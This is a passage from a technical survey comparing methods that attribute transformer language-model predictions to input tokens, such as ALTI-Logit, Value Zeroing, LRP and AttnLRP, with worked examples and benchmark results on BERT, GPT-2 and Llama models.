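A contribution to one word's logit can be hard to interpret, because the same vector may also raise the logits of many other words. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

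To explain why a model prefers word $w$ to word $f$, Ferrando and colleagues subtract each token's contribution to $f$ from its contribution to $w$. This is the same as projecting onto $U_w - U_f$. Take the pre-norm summands from the worked example as the parts of a final vector, ignore the final normalization, and let the two words have output vectors $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0,1)$:

| | Share of length | Added to $w$ | Added to $f$ | Difference |
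|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 49% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Token 2 | 34% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Token 3 | 17% | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Token 2 adds almost as much to $w$ as token 1 does, but it also adds to the other word, so it accounts for only a quarter of the preference. Token 3 lowers both words equally, so it has no effect on the choice.

In one of the study's examples, GPT-2 Small continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have". ALTI-Logit attributes this choice mainly to "report", the singular noun that determines the verb, even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer. Ferrando and colleagues also compared GPT-2 XL's correct and incorrect predictions on grammatical tasks. The model was considerably more likely to be wrong when the words that should decide the answer contributed little.

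The sign of a contribution also helps distinguish attention heads. Earlier work found that some heads in GPT-2 Small promote the correct name and others suppress it in sentences like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to". ALTI-Logit shows that both kinds of head use the same earlier mention of "Evelyn", with opposite effects on the logit. A length score would be large for both contributions but would not show that they conflict.

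### Where the feed-forward networks go

ALTI-Logit does not divide the feed-forward terms $o^\ell_t\cdot U_w$ among the input tokens. It keeps them as separate terms at the predicting position $t$, so the token scores add up to only part of the logit. But the contributions of earlier positions do include the effects of their feed-forward networks, because those networks have already changed the vectors that attention takes from those positions.

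The omitted terms can depend on earlier words. Ferrando and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 that consistently favors singular verbs after singular subjects. The subject is usually several words back, so the neuron relies on attention to bring information about it to the predicting position. ALTI-Logit nevertheless assigns none of the neuron's contribution to the subject. If attention mostly carries information that later feed-forward networks turn into a prediction, the method will underestimate the contributions of the words that information came from.

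### The extension to Llama 3

The 2023 experiments used GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) extended ALTI-Logit to the Llama family by adding support for RMSNorm and grouped-query attention. The extended method was tested on Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using sentences in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

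In examples from the smaller model, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the verb's subject but also to the start-of-text token, which carries no information about grammatical number. Arras and colleagues do not explain this. Rollout is one possible cause, since in a decoder it tends to concentrate credit on the first position. Comparing the scores with those of the simpler Logit version, which doesn't use rollout, would show how much of the credit comes from rollout.

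They did not adapt the method to BERT, because the post-norm layout and the task of filling in masked words would have required a substantial redesign. In a post-norm model, every normalization rescales all the earlier contributions, so the final vector isn't a plain sum of what the layers added. BERT also passes the final vector through another nonlinear layer before it predicts a masked word. The rescaling can be handled in principle, though. When Mickus and colleagues applied their split by component to BERT, they tracked every term through all of its normalizations, and the same approach would work for contributions to a word.

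### Applications to current open models

Some recent studies use the projection without tracing the contributions back to the input. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) adds up the contributions to the predicted token from each of two sets of positions, to compare their influence when instructions from different roles conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies* makes a similar comparison between two groups of prompt tokens.

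Skipping the tracing step could bias such comparisons. In a decoder, the later of two instructions can incorporate information from the earlier one, but not the reverse, so the later instruction may be credited with content that came from the earlier one.

Cascone and colleagues apply a more complete method, MALT, to nine open-weight models that describe videos with sound. MALT starts from the predicted word's output vector and works down through the layers at the predicting position. At each feed-forward network, it computes the input direction that accounts for the network's effect on the logit, and adds this to the direction carried down so far. It then projects the attention vectors onto the combined direction. The resulting scores include both attention's direct contribution to the logit and its contribution through later feed-forward networks.

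ALTI-Logit traces positions back to input tokens but doesn't go through the feed-forward networks. MALT goes through those networks at the predicting position, but it doesn't trace the positions that attention reads any further back.

The feed-forward networks in these models need a separate rule because each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the input, $z$ and $u$, and scales the product by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. MALT treats that factor as a constant and divides the product equally between $z$ and $u$. If token A supplies all of $z = 2$ and token B all of $u = 3$, each gets credit for half of the product, 6. Giving all of it to A or all of it to B would also preserve the total. Cascone and colleagues tried five ways of dividing the product. The absolute contributions changed, but video contributed more than audio in every model under all five.

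On 74,771 generated tokens, MALT's terms added up to the logit with an average error of 0.11%. Some of those terms don't belong to any input token. In the six models with value biases, the terms that MALT assigns to no source made up 38% to 88% of the logits for words that describe a sound in the video ("crying") or name what makes it ("baby"). In the three models without value biases, the figure was 13% to 22%, all of it from text that comes before the video and audio.

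Contrasting two words may not remove this effect, because their output vectors can align differently with the same bias. When Cascone and colleagues compared each word describing a sound with the model's next choice, the terms without a source were most often the largest influence in five of the six models with value biases, and in none of the other three.

They also ran ALTI-Logit on three of the models, where its position scores covered a median of 12% to 54% of the logit. MALT's terms other than the bias covered 100%, 63% and 24%. The 24% was on VideoLLaMA2.1, where ALTI-Logit covered 35%, so MALT accounts for the entire logit but doesn't always assign more of it to the input than ALTI-Logit does.

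To see whether the contributions follow the right source, Cascone and colleagues exchanged the soundtracks of 25 pairs of clips, so that each video showed one event while the audio carried another. These are the average contributions in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B:

| Words in the caption | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| For the event on screen | 8.32 | 0.19 |
| For the event in the soundtrack | 0.00 | 5.90 |

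Six models produced enough words for the event in the soundtrack to allow a comparison, between 20 and 43 each. Audio contributed more than video to these words in all six models. The separation was weakest in MiniCPM-o 4.5, at 16.94 for audio and 10.40 for video. MALT assigns contributions to the positions that attention reads, so part of that video contribution could be sound information that moved to video positions in earlier layers.

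## What the split holds fixed

The summands add up to exactly the attention block's output for a given text only when the attention weights and, in a post-norm block, the divisor $s(y)$ are held at their values for that text. Removing a token would also change the weights and the divisor, so the token's summand is not the change in output that its removal would cause.

### How removing a token changes the divisor

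In the worked example, token 3's summand is $(-0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25)$, with a length of 0.61. Suppose we delete the vector that attention takes from token 3, leave everything else as it was, and normalize again. The sum $y$ changes from $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ to $(4, 2.5, -1, -1.5)$. Its mean is still 1, but its standard deviation rises from 2 to 2.32, so the output is now $(1.29, 0.65, -0.86, -1.08)$ instead of $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The difference that token 3 made is therefore

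$$(-0.29,\ 0.35,\ -0.14,\ 0.08),$$

which has a length of 0.49 and points 31 degrees away from the summand.

The gap arises because token 3 partly opposed the other tokens. Without it the divisor is larger, and the vectors of tokens 1 and 2 shrink by 14%. In general, leaving out the output bias,

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) - \mathrm{LN}(y - y_j) = T_{i,j} + \left(1 - \frac{s(y)}{s(y-y_j)}\right)\sum_{k\neq j} T_{i,k}.$$

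The first term is the summand. The second is the token's effect on everyone else's share, and the decomposition has no place for it.

This second term can cancel the first completely. Before the learned weights are applied, normalization gives every vector the same length, so deleting a token can change the output's direction but not its length. Suppose one token's part of $y$, after subtracting the means, has the same direction as $y$ and half its length. The rest of $y$ then has that direction too, and normalization rescales it to the original output. Deleting the token changes nothing, although ALTI would credit it with half the output. That doesn't make the credit wrong, since deleting the other half instead would also change nothing. The effects of removing each token don't have to sum to the output. In the worked example, removing each token separately, including token 1's skip vector,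 gives three changes that sum to $(1.07, -0.33, -0.87, 0.12)$, which is far from the output.

In a pre-norm block, unlike a post-norm one, deleting $a_{i,j}$ with the attention weights fixed changes the block's output by exactly $a_{i,j}$. This no longer holds after the next normalization, because the deletion also changes the standard deviation that the normalization divides by.

### Exact or approximate?

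Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, describe almost the same split as approximate. They trained small models to match captions to one-dimensional images, each a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, and wanted to separate the influence of what a pixel shows from the influence of where it is. In a pre-norm model, the vector that enters the first layer is a token embedding $E$ plus a position embedding $P$. Writing $\hat{E}$ and $\hat{P}$ for these vectors minus their means, the normalized vector is

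$$\mathrm{LN}(E+P) = \frac{\hat{E}}{s(E+P)}\odot\gamma + \frac{\hat{P}}{s(E+P)}\odot\gamma + \beta .$$

This is the distributive law of Kobayashi and colleagues, applied to two parts of one vector instead of to several tokens. The terms add up exactly, but they don't fully separate the influences of $E$ and $P$. Both affect the divisor, so a different position embedding would also change the "token" term. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore call the split approximate.

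The distinction matters when deleting a term. In their simpler models, which have no normalization, each attention score before the softmax splits into parts that depend only on the embeddings they are named after, apart from some bias terms, so setting one part to zero doesn't change the others. When they zeroed the part that combines the attending position's token embedding with the other position's position embedding, accuracy on unseen pairs of objects fell from 82% to 55%. Guessing which object is on the left would give 50%. For the model with normalization, they describe the terms but don't report deleting any.

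### How removing a token changes the attention weights

Holding the attention weights fixed can matter much more than holding the divisor fixed. Suppose a token in one head attends to two others, A with a weight of 0.8 and B with 0.2, and their value vectors are the single numbers 1 and 6. The head outputs $0.8 + 1.2 = 2$, so A's part is 0.8. But if we mask A, all the attention goes to B and the output rises to 6, so including A lowers the output by 4 even though its part is positive.

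Masking token $j$ divides every remaining weight in that head by $1-\alpha_{i,j}$, because the softmax makes the weights sum to one. If $v_j$ is the token's value vector and $z$ is the head's output, the difference that the token makes is

$$\frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{1-\alpha_{i,j}}\,(v_j - z).$$

The effect of masking a token depends on how far its value vector is from the head's output, whereas the token's part of the sum is $\alpha_{i,j}v_j$. If its value vector equals the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, masking it doesn't change the output, however much attention it gets. By contrast, an attention sink with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector near zero adds almost nothing to the sum, but masking it makes the head's output about five times as long, because the remaining weights are rescaled from a total of 0.2 to 1.

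Even this formula covers only one head in one layer. Deleting a word from the text also changes the vectors at other positions in earlier layers, which in turn change the queries and keys in later layers.

### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* takes a middle course between the exact split and full removal. The study's method, Value Zeroing, replaces token $j$'s value vector with zeros in every head but keeps the queries, the keys and hence the attention weights. It then recomputes the rest of the layer and compares the result with the original. If $o_i$ is the layer's output at position $i$ and $o_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without token $j$'s value vector, the score is the cosine distance

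$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(o_i^{\neg j},\ o_i\right).$$

Zeroing the value vector also removes its bias, so the vector removed is exactly the $a_{i,j}$ of the 2021 derivation. One can therefore compute the score by subtracting $a_{i,j}$ from $y$ and rerunning the remaining steps. For a passage of 122 tokens, this sends 14,884 vectors through the feed-forward network instead of 122.

Stopping at the end of the attention block, without a feed-forward step, the worked example gives:

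| | Share of vector length | ALTI share | Value Zeroing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 57% | 78% | 0.010 |
| Token 2 | 23% | 22% | 0.051 |
| Token 3 | 20% | 0% | 0.030 |

Token 1 falls from first to last because Value Zeroing keeps the skip connection and removes only the small vector that token 1 contributes to its own output through attention. Removing the skip vector as well would give token 1 a score of 0.293. Token 3 gets more than half of token 2's score, although ALTI gives it zero, because a vector that opposes the output still changes the output's direction.

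The score for token 3 can be computed from the change of length 0.49 found above. When two vectors have the same length, as they do here, their cosine distance is the squared length of their difference divided by twice the squared length of either one, which gives $0.49^2/(2\times 2^2) = 0.030$. So a token whose removal changes the output half as much gets a quarter of the score. This concentrates the scores on a few tokens, and that concentration alone may help when rollout multiplies the scores across layers.

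Value Zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and recomputes the divisor in both of the layer's normalizations and the feed-forward network's output, but it still holds the attention weights fixed. In the example with A and B, zeroing A's value would lower the head's output from 2 to 1.2, the same 0.8 as before, whereas masking A would raise it.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* defends holding the attention weights fixed. Removing the whole vector $x_j$ would change the token's query and key, and therefore the attention weights, so the comparison would mix two attention patterns. That is a good reason if the aim is to describe how a layer mixed its inputs for a given text. It is less convincing if the aim is to find which tokens the prediction depended on, because a token that draws attention away from others also affects the prediction.

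### Relevance propagation with both quantities fixed

Researchers working on a separate family of methods arrived at the same two constants for a different reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, starts with the model's score for a class or word and divides it backward through the network, one layer at a time. In a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, each input receives a share of every output's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what it contributed:

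$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (apart from biases), a property called conservation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a purely linear network, each input's relevance equals the effect of removing it. Attention and normalization are not linear, so passing relevance through them requires choosing a rule.

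Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, began with gradient times input, which is the simplest such rule, and checked where it breaks conservation. Layer normalization breaks it almost completely. The total relevance that comes out on the input side is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

times the total on the output side, where $\varepsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth survives.

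Normalization does this because doubling its input leaves its output unchanged. The worked example makes the collapse visible. If we shrink one token's part of $y$ very slightly, and express the change in the output per unit of shrinkage, we get

- token 1: $(0.125,\ -0.125,\ -0.125,\ 0.125)$
- token 2: $(0.25,\ -0.25,\ 0.25,\ -0.25)$
- token 3: $(-0.375,\ 0.375,\ -0.125,\ 0.125)$

These parts add up to zero, because each is the token's summand minus its component along the output. They correctly describe the effect of a small change, but they can't serve as shares of the output. Holding the divisor fixed restores the missing components, and the parts again sum to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$.

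Gradient times input does not conserve the total in attention heads whenever the matching scores between queries and keys vary together with the input vectors. Ali and colleagues expect this to be common because the scores are computed from those vectors.

Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalization's divisor as constants, exactly as the token split does. Both steps become linear, and the ordinary LRP rule applies. The token that is attending gets no relevance for its query. In code, it is enough to tell the software not to differentiate through these two quantities and then compute gradient times input as usual. If the feed-forward neurons also keep a fixed slope of $g(X)/X$, as in the version that Arras and colleagues use, this is the frozen network of TensorLens, and the token scores match those of DecompX except for the treatment of biases. (Ali and colleagues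 used the ordinary gradient for those neurons.)

They also tested the two constants separately. They started with a text of "unknown" tokens, restored the real tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where a larger area is better.

| Held fixed | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweets: emotion | Tweets: hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient times input) | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
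| Attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| Normalization's divisor | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.838 |

Most of the gain comes from holding the layer normalization divisor fixed. Holding the attention weights fixed helps less, and slightly worsened results on IMDB when used alone. Later work has mostly kept the divisor fixed but disagreed about whether to fix the attention weights.

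### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that stopping at the attention weights avoids the difficulty without solving it. Their method, AttnLRP, still treats the normalization's divisor as a constant, but it passes relevance on to the queries and keys in three steps.

1. Each product of an attention weight and a value passes half its relevance to the weight and half to the value.
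2. The relevance of the weights goes back through the softmax. If $Z_i$ is a score before the softmax, $\alpha_i$ the resulting weight and $R_i$ the relevance of that weight, the score receives $Z_i\left(R_i - \alpha_i\sum_k R_k\right)$.
3. Each score is a product of a query and a key, which again get half each.

In the example with A and B, suppose the scores are 1.39 and 0, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the relevance to divide is the head's output of 2. With fixed weights, A gets 0.8 and B gets 1.2. AttnLRP gives the values half of these amounts, 0.4 and 0.6. The other half goes to the weights, and the softmax rule then assigns $1.39 \times (0.4 - 0.8) = -0.55$ to A's score and zero to B's. Half of the −0.55 goes to A's key, leaving A with about 0.12 in total, and the other half goes to the query of the attending token.

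The negative sign is right, because a higher score for A would draw attention away from B's larger value and lower the output. But A's total is positive, even though masking A raised the output by 4. The relevance that reaches the tokens totals only 0.45, out of the original 2. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss for the softmax because the softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, which works like a built-in bias.

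A weakness of splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product is that the shares depend on the order of multiplication, as You et al. show with $2\times3\times4 = 24$. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, halving the relevance at each step gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. Splitting all three at once would give 8 each. Setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the product by the full 24, whatever the order.

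An attention network without a softmax can compute the same function in two orders, $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$. In one such network, trained to recognize handwritten digits, AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. A standard transformer applies the softmax between the two multiplications, which fixes their order, so this inconsistency can't arise in the same way. But the result shows that the half-and-half rule partly reflects how the calculation is written. Giving everything to the value avoids the dependence on order, though that is also a convention.

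Fixed-weight scores can predict the effect of removing a token better than AttnLRP, even though AttnLRP includes a dependence that they ignore. In BERT, You and colleagues found that on short movie-review sentences, fixed-weight scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with the effects of masking single tokens, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were level. Fixing the weights helped most in the middle and later layers. Their test masks a token out of attention, so the remaining weights do change. They suggest that the softmax rule fails because it relies on the slope at the current weights, which can be a poor guide to a change as large as removing a token. In the example, the slope with respect to A's score is −0.8, while the full effect is −4. In deletion tests on larger models, however, Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than the fixed-weight version.

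The strongest reason to look beyond fixed attention weights is that some information affects the output largely by changing those weights. For example, a method that fixes the weights gives no credit to rotary position embeddings. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods for transformers overlook position encoding entirely, and that this breaks conservation.

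The omission would matter for the left-right models of Yamamoto and colleagues. Some of their heads attend to whichever object is further right, and removing the position-dependent part of the attention scores nearly destroyed the models' ability to tell left from right. With the attention weights fixed, a token split would show which object such a head read from, but not that the head attended to it because of its position. The split would still capture some information about position, because these models also carry position in their value vectors. Removing it there also lowered accuracy, to 50%.

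## How the scores compare when tested

Researchers test contribution scores mainly by removing high-scoring tokens and measuring how much the prediction changes, or by checking whether the word that should decide the answer scores highly. No method does best on every test. ALTI and then DecompX led the tests on BERT in 2022 and 2023. On recent Llama models, methods that pass relevance back through the attention weights have done better, and in one comparison plain attention weights beat most of the other methods.

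### Deletion tests on BERT

In the ALTI study, Ferrando and colleagues deleted up to half of each text's tokens, starting with the highest-scoring. These are the results for BERT on SST-2, where comprehensiveness is the drop in probability from deleting the top tokens and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
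|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 | 0.270 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.204 | 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 |

ALTI had the highest comprehensiveness in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes by a small margin. For DistilBERT on subject-verb agreement, ALTI scored 0.382 and integrated gradients scored 0.372.

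Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI scores 58% higher than integrated gradients on average. That figure matches the average for the four BERT results alone, while the same calculation for RoBERTa and DistilBERT gives 29%. The study gives two figures for BERT on Yelp, and using the lower one instead of the higher reduces the BERT average from 58% to 51%. With either figure, ALTI's score on Yelp is about twice the 0.111 for integrated gradients.

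Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX in a similar way, but replaced tokens with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them. The table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability, so a larger drop is better. These numbers can't be compared with those above, because the two studies remove tokens differently and average over different amounts.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
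|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

On MNLI and QNLI, where the input is a pair of texts, ALTI is barely ahead of GlobEnc and behind both gradient methods. Its lead over gradients in the earlier study therefore doesn't hold on every task.

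One likely reason is that ALTI gives each token the same score for every class. In an MNLI example whose correct label is "entailment", GlobEnc and ALTI gave weight to the words "or bolted", but DecompX shows that those words mattered for a different label, "contradiction".

Without its classifier step, DecompX falls below ALTI on SST-2 and HateXplain but stays ahead on MNLI (0.591) and QNLI (0.380). The gradient methods had no advantage comparable to that step, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced each token's gradient scores to a length, which discards the sign. The comparison doesn't show whether DecompX would beat gradient scores that kept their signs.

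Another test measured the classifier's accuracy when it was given only the tokens each method ranked highest. On SST-2, keeping the top 10% ranked by DecompX lowered accuracy by 2.6 points from 92.9%. The drop was 7.3 points with the best of the other vector-based methods and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

In another test, a new BERT model was trained on only the top 20% of tokens from each SST-2 sentence. It scored 92.2 with the tokens chosen by DecompX, 88.3 with ALTI's, 72.4 with GlobEnc's and 64.6 with those of integrated gradients. This test avoids the main weakness of deletion tests, because shortened texts are no longer unusual for a model that has trained on them. But DecompX picks tokens that favor the class the original model predicted, so the choice of tokens can itself reveal the prediction. For example, if the model predicted that a review calling a film "charming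 but dull" was negative, DecompX might keep only "dull". ALTI doesn't use the predicted class, so its 88.3 is in some ways more impressive than DecompX's 92.2.

### Finding the word that decides the grammar

One way to test scores without deleting anything is to use sentences with a known cue. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* takes 4,276 sentences like the one about the pictures of Martha from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical tests, and uses half of them for evaluation. It hides the word that has to agree with the cue and measures, at each layer, what share of the hidden position's scores falls on the cue.

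Raw attention weights did worse than random scores, and vector lengths for attention alone did much better. But the cue words got almost no weight when the lengths also included the skip connection and layer normalization. Value Zeroing gave the cue words the most weight of any of these single-layer scores.

The study then used rollout to combine the layers. As a reference, it blanked out one token at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct word fell. These are the rank correlations with that reference:

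| Method | BERT as released | BERT after training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector lengths, whole attention block | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times input | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing ranks first, but even its correlations are weak. The test itself may partly explain this. If a single word decides the answer, blanking out any other word changes very little, so the reference ranks most of the sentence by tiny differences, an order no method could be expected to reproduce. The rollout results agree with the single-layer ones in one respect, since lengths for the whole block do worse than lengths for attention alone in both.

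Modarressi and colleagues object to removing one token at a time. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective may leave the prediction unchanged because the other remains. Both words then look unimportant, although the prediction depends on them. They tested Value Zeroing with rollout on RoBERTa by masking many tokens at once, and it did poorly on both SST-2 and MNLI. They acknowledge that the difference in setup may have contributed, since they used trained classifiers instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences.

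The objection is strong for reviews and weaker for sentences with a single cue. Some BLiMP sentences, however, have more than one cue. In the ALTI-Logit study, Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of verb sentences because many of them begin with phrases like "many people", where either word shows that the verb should be plural. The Value Zeroing study includes one of those two sets.

### The subject-verb benchmark for decoders

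Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit against gradients and token removal on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, again with known cues. Both ALTI-Logit and the simpler Logit version matched the cues better than the other methods did. Tracing contributions back to the input, which only ALTI-Logit does, helped most when the cue was far from the predicted word.

Arras and colleagues built a larger and more careful benchmark in 2025, using about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each sentence has at least one distracting noun between the subject and the verb, singular if the subject is plural and vice versa. The scores have to explain why the model preferred one verb form to the other, and the test uses only sentences where the model chose correctly.

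The main measure is mean reciprocal rank. If the subject gets the highest score in a sentence, the sentence counts as 1, if it comes second, 1/2, and if it comes third, 1/3. The table shows the averages:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
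| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit is clearly best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama. (The random baseline is lower for BERT because its inputs are longer. A decoder sees only the words before the verb, a median of 8 or 9 tokens.)

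Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. Rotary position embeddings do not seem to account for it, because AttnLRP also beats fixed-weight LRP on BERT, which does not use them. They were a plausible cause because Llama uses them and GPT-2 does not, and because they act only through the attention weights, which AttnLRP tries to explain.

Another possible explanation is the high score that ALTI-Logit tends to give the start-of-text token in Llama. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject is among ALTI-Logit's top two tokens in 69% of sentences. If the start token ranked above the subject whenever the subject was not first, leaving out the start token could raise ALTI-Logit's average from 0.623 to as much as 0.845, above AttnLRP's 0.814. The real gain would almost certainly be smaller, but this would be easy to check.

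Errors in the labels can matter as much as the choice of method. Ferrando and colleagues used a similar set of sentences in 2023, but Arras and colleagues found that the labels always marked the first subject, even when it belonged to a different verb. In "When it rains, the roads near the river flood", for example, that rule would mark "it" as the subject of "flood". With the correct subjects, ALTI-Logit scores 0.81 on GPT-2 small instead of about 0.60. That difference is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the same model.

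The methods' ranking also depends on the measure. When Arras and colleagues measured the share of positive scores that falls on the subject, fixed-weight LRP scored slightly higher than ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small (0.367 against 0.342). Another measure counts a token as correct if the subject has a positive score and every other token has a score of zero or below. Nearly every method did worse than random scores on this measure, and Arras and colleagues concluded that its assumption was wrong; other words can evidently support the right verb form too.

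*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks, citing the method's superior faithfulness. The Llama results support that choice, but the GPT-2 results suggest that AttnLRP may not be more faithful on every model.

### Deletion tests on current decoders

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared a wide range of methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They replaced the starting vectors of selected tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token. Each figure below is that probability with only the top-ranked tokens kept, minus the probability with those tokens removed. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over different numbers of top-ranked tokens, and higher is better. Known 1000 contains factual statements to complete, SQuAD v2.0 contains questions about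 a paragraph, and IMDb contains movie reviews.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout of attention weights | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
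| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain attention weights, when averaged, do surprisingly well. They beat integrated gradients and DePass on all three datasets and come close to the best-scoring method on SQuAD. The setup helps them because the test never removes special tokens such as the start-of-text token, where attention weights are most misleading, and on SQuAD and IMDb it removes only words from the paragraph or review.

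That can't be the whole explanation, because attention weights came last in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's test, which also exempted attention sinks. But that test removed value vectors inside each layer, whereas Jantsch and colleagues removed words from the input.

Ferrando and Voita's Information Flow Routes, which applies ALTI's closeness score to decoders, does worse than random on two of the three datasets. It doesn't measure the effect on the predicted word, so we can't infer from this result how ALTI-Logit would have done. DePass also does much worse than we would expect from Hong and colleagues' tests on Llama 2.

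Layer-wise Target Propagation, which ranks first on all three datasets, is closely related to AttnLRP. It works backward from the predicted word through queries, keys and values, and uses AttnLRP's rule for the softmax. Cascone and colleagues note that Dual Path Attribution, a method by the same four researchers, follows the same rules as AttnLRP at its default settings. The first-place ranking therefore fits the Llama results on subject-verb agreement, although the comparison doesn't include AttnLRP itself, ALTI-Logit or DecompX.

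Cascone and colleagues found smaller differences between methods on three models that describe videos with sound. They replaced the sound with silence or the picture with black frames, and checked whether each method had predicted the effect on the words in the caption. AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit did about as well as their own method, MALT. Attention-based scores did worse, and gradient times input was close to chance or below it. This test is easier than ranking single words, because each method only has to divide the credit between sound and picture.

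### Unusual inputs

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for the problem of unusual inputs in its definition of faithfulness, which counts a masking test as valid only if the model saw masked contexts during training.

BERT partly meets that condition. Its training replaces only about 12% of the words at a time with the mask token, while deletion tests often remove half the text or more. An ordinary decoder is not trained on masked text.

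The choice of replacement matters too. In Llama, a token whose starting vector is replaced with zeros still affects attention. In the first layer, its key is zero, so its matching score with every query is zero. The softmax still gives a score of zero some attention, so the position takes up part of the total while contributing nothing. Its own query is also zero, so it attends equally to every position available to it and takes in an average of the words before it. Masking a token out of attention has neither effect. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises comparing methods only under identical changes to the input. Such differences may help explain why DePass did well in one study and badly in another.

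### When other tokens take over

Replacing an input can fail to reveal its contribution, even when the replacement looks natural, because the model may get the same evidence from another input. Cascone and colleagues observed this directly by using MALT to divide the logit among its sources before and after the change. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, silencing the audio lowered by 0.66 its average contribution to words that name the source of a sound, but the contribution from video rose by 0.69, and the logit hardly changed.

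Judged only by the change in the logit, the audio would seem to have contributed nothing. For this model, the sign of the audio contribution matched the sign of the change in the logit for only 48% of words. Cascone and colleagues then averaged the effect of removing the audio with the video present and with the video already removed. Agreement with this fairer reference rose to 95%. As with "great" and "amusing", the remedy is to remove the alternatives as well.

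The remedy fails if the replacement carries meaning. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, replacing the sound with silence and the picture with black frames raised the median logit of the original words from 107 to 129, so these replacements are not neutral for that model. The agreement for that model was only 31%.

### What a grammatical cue can establish

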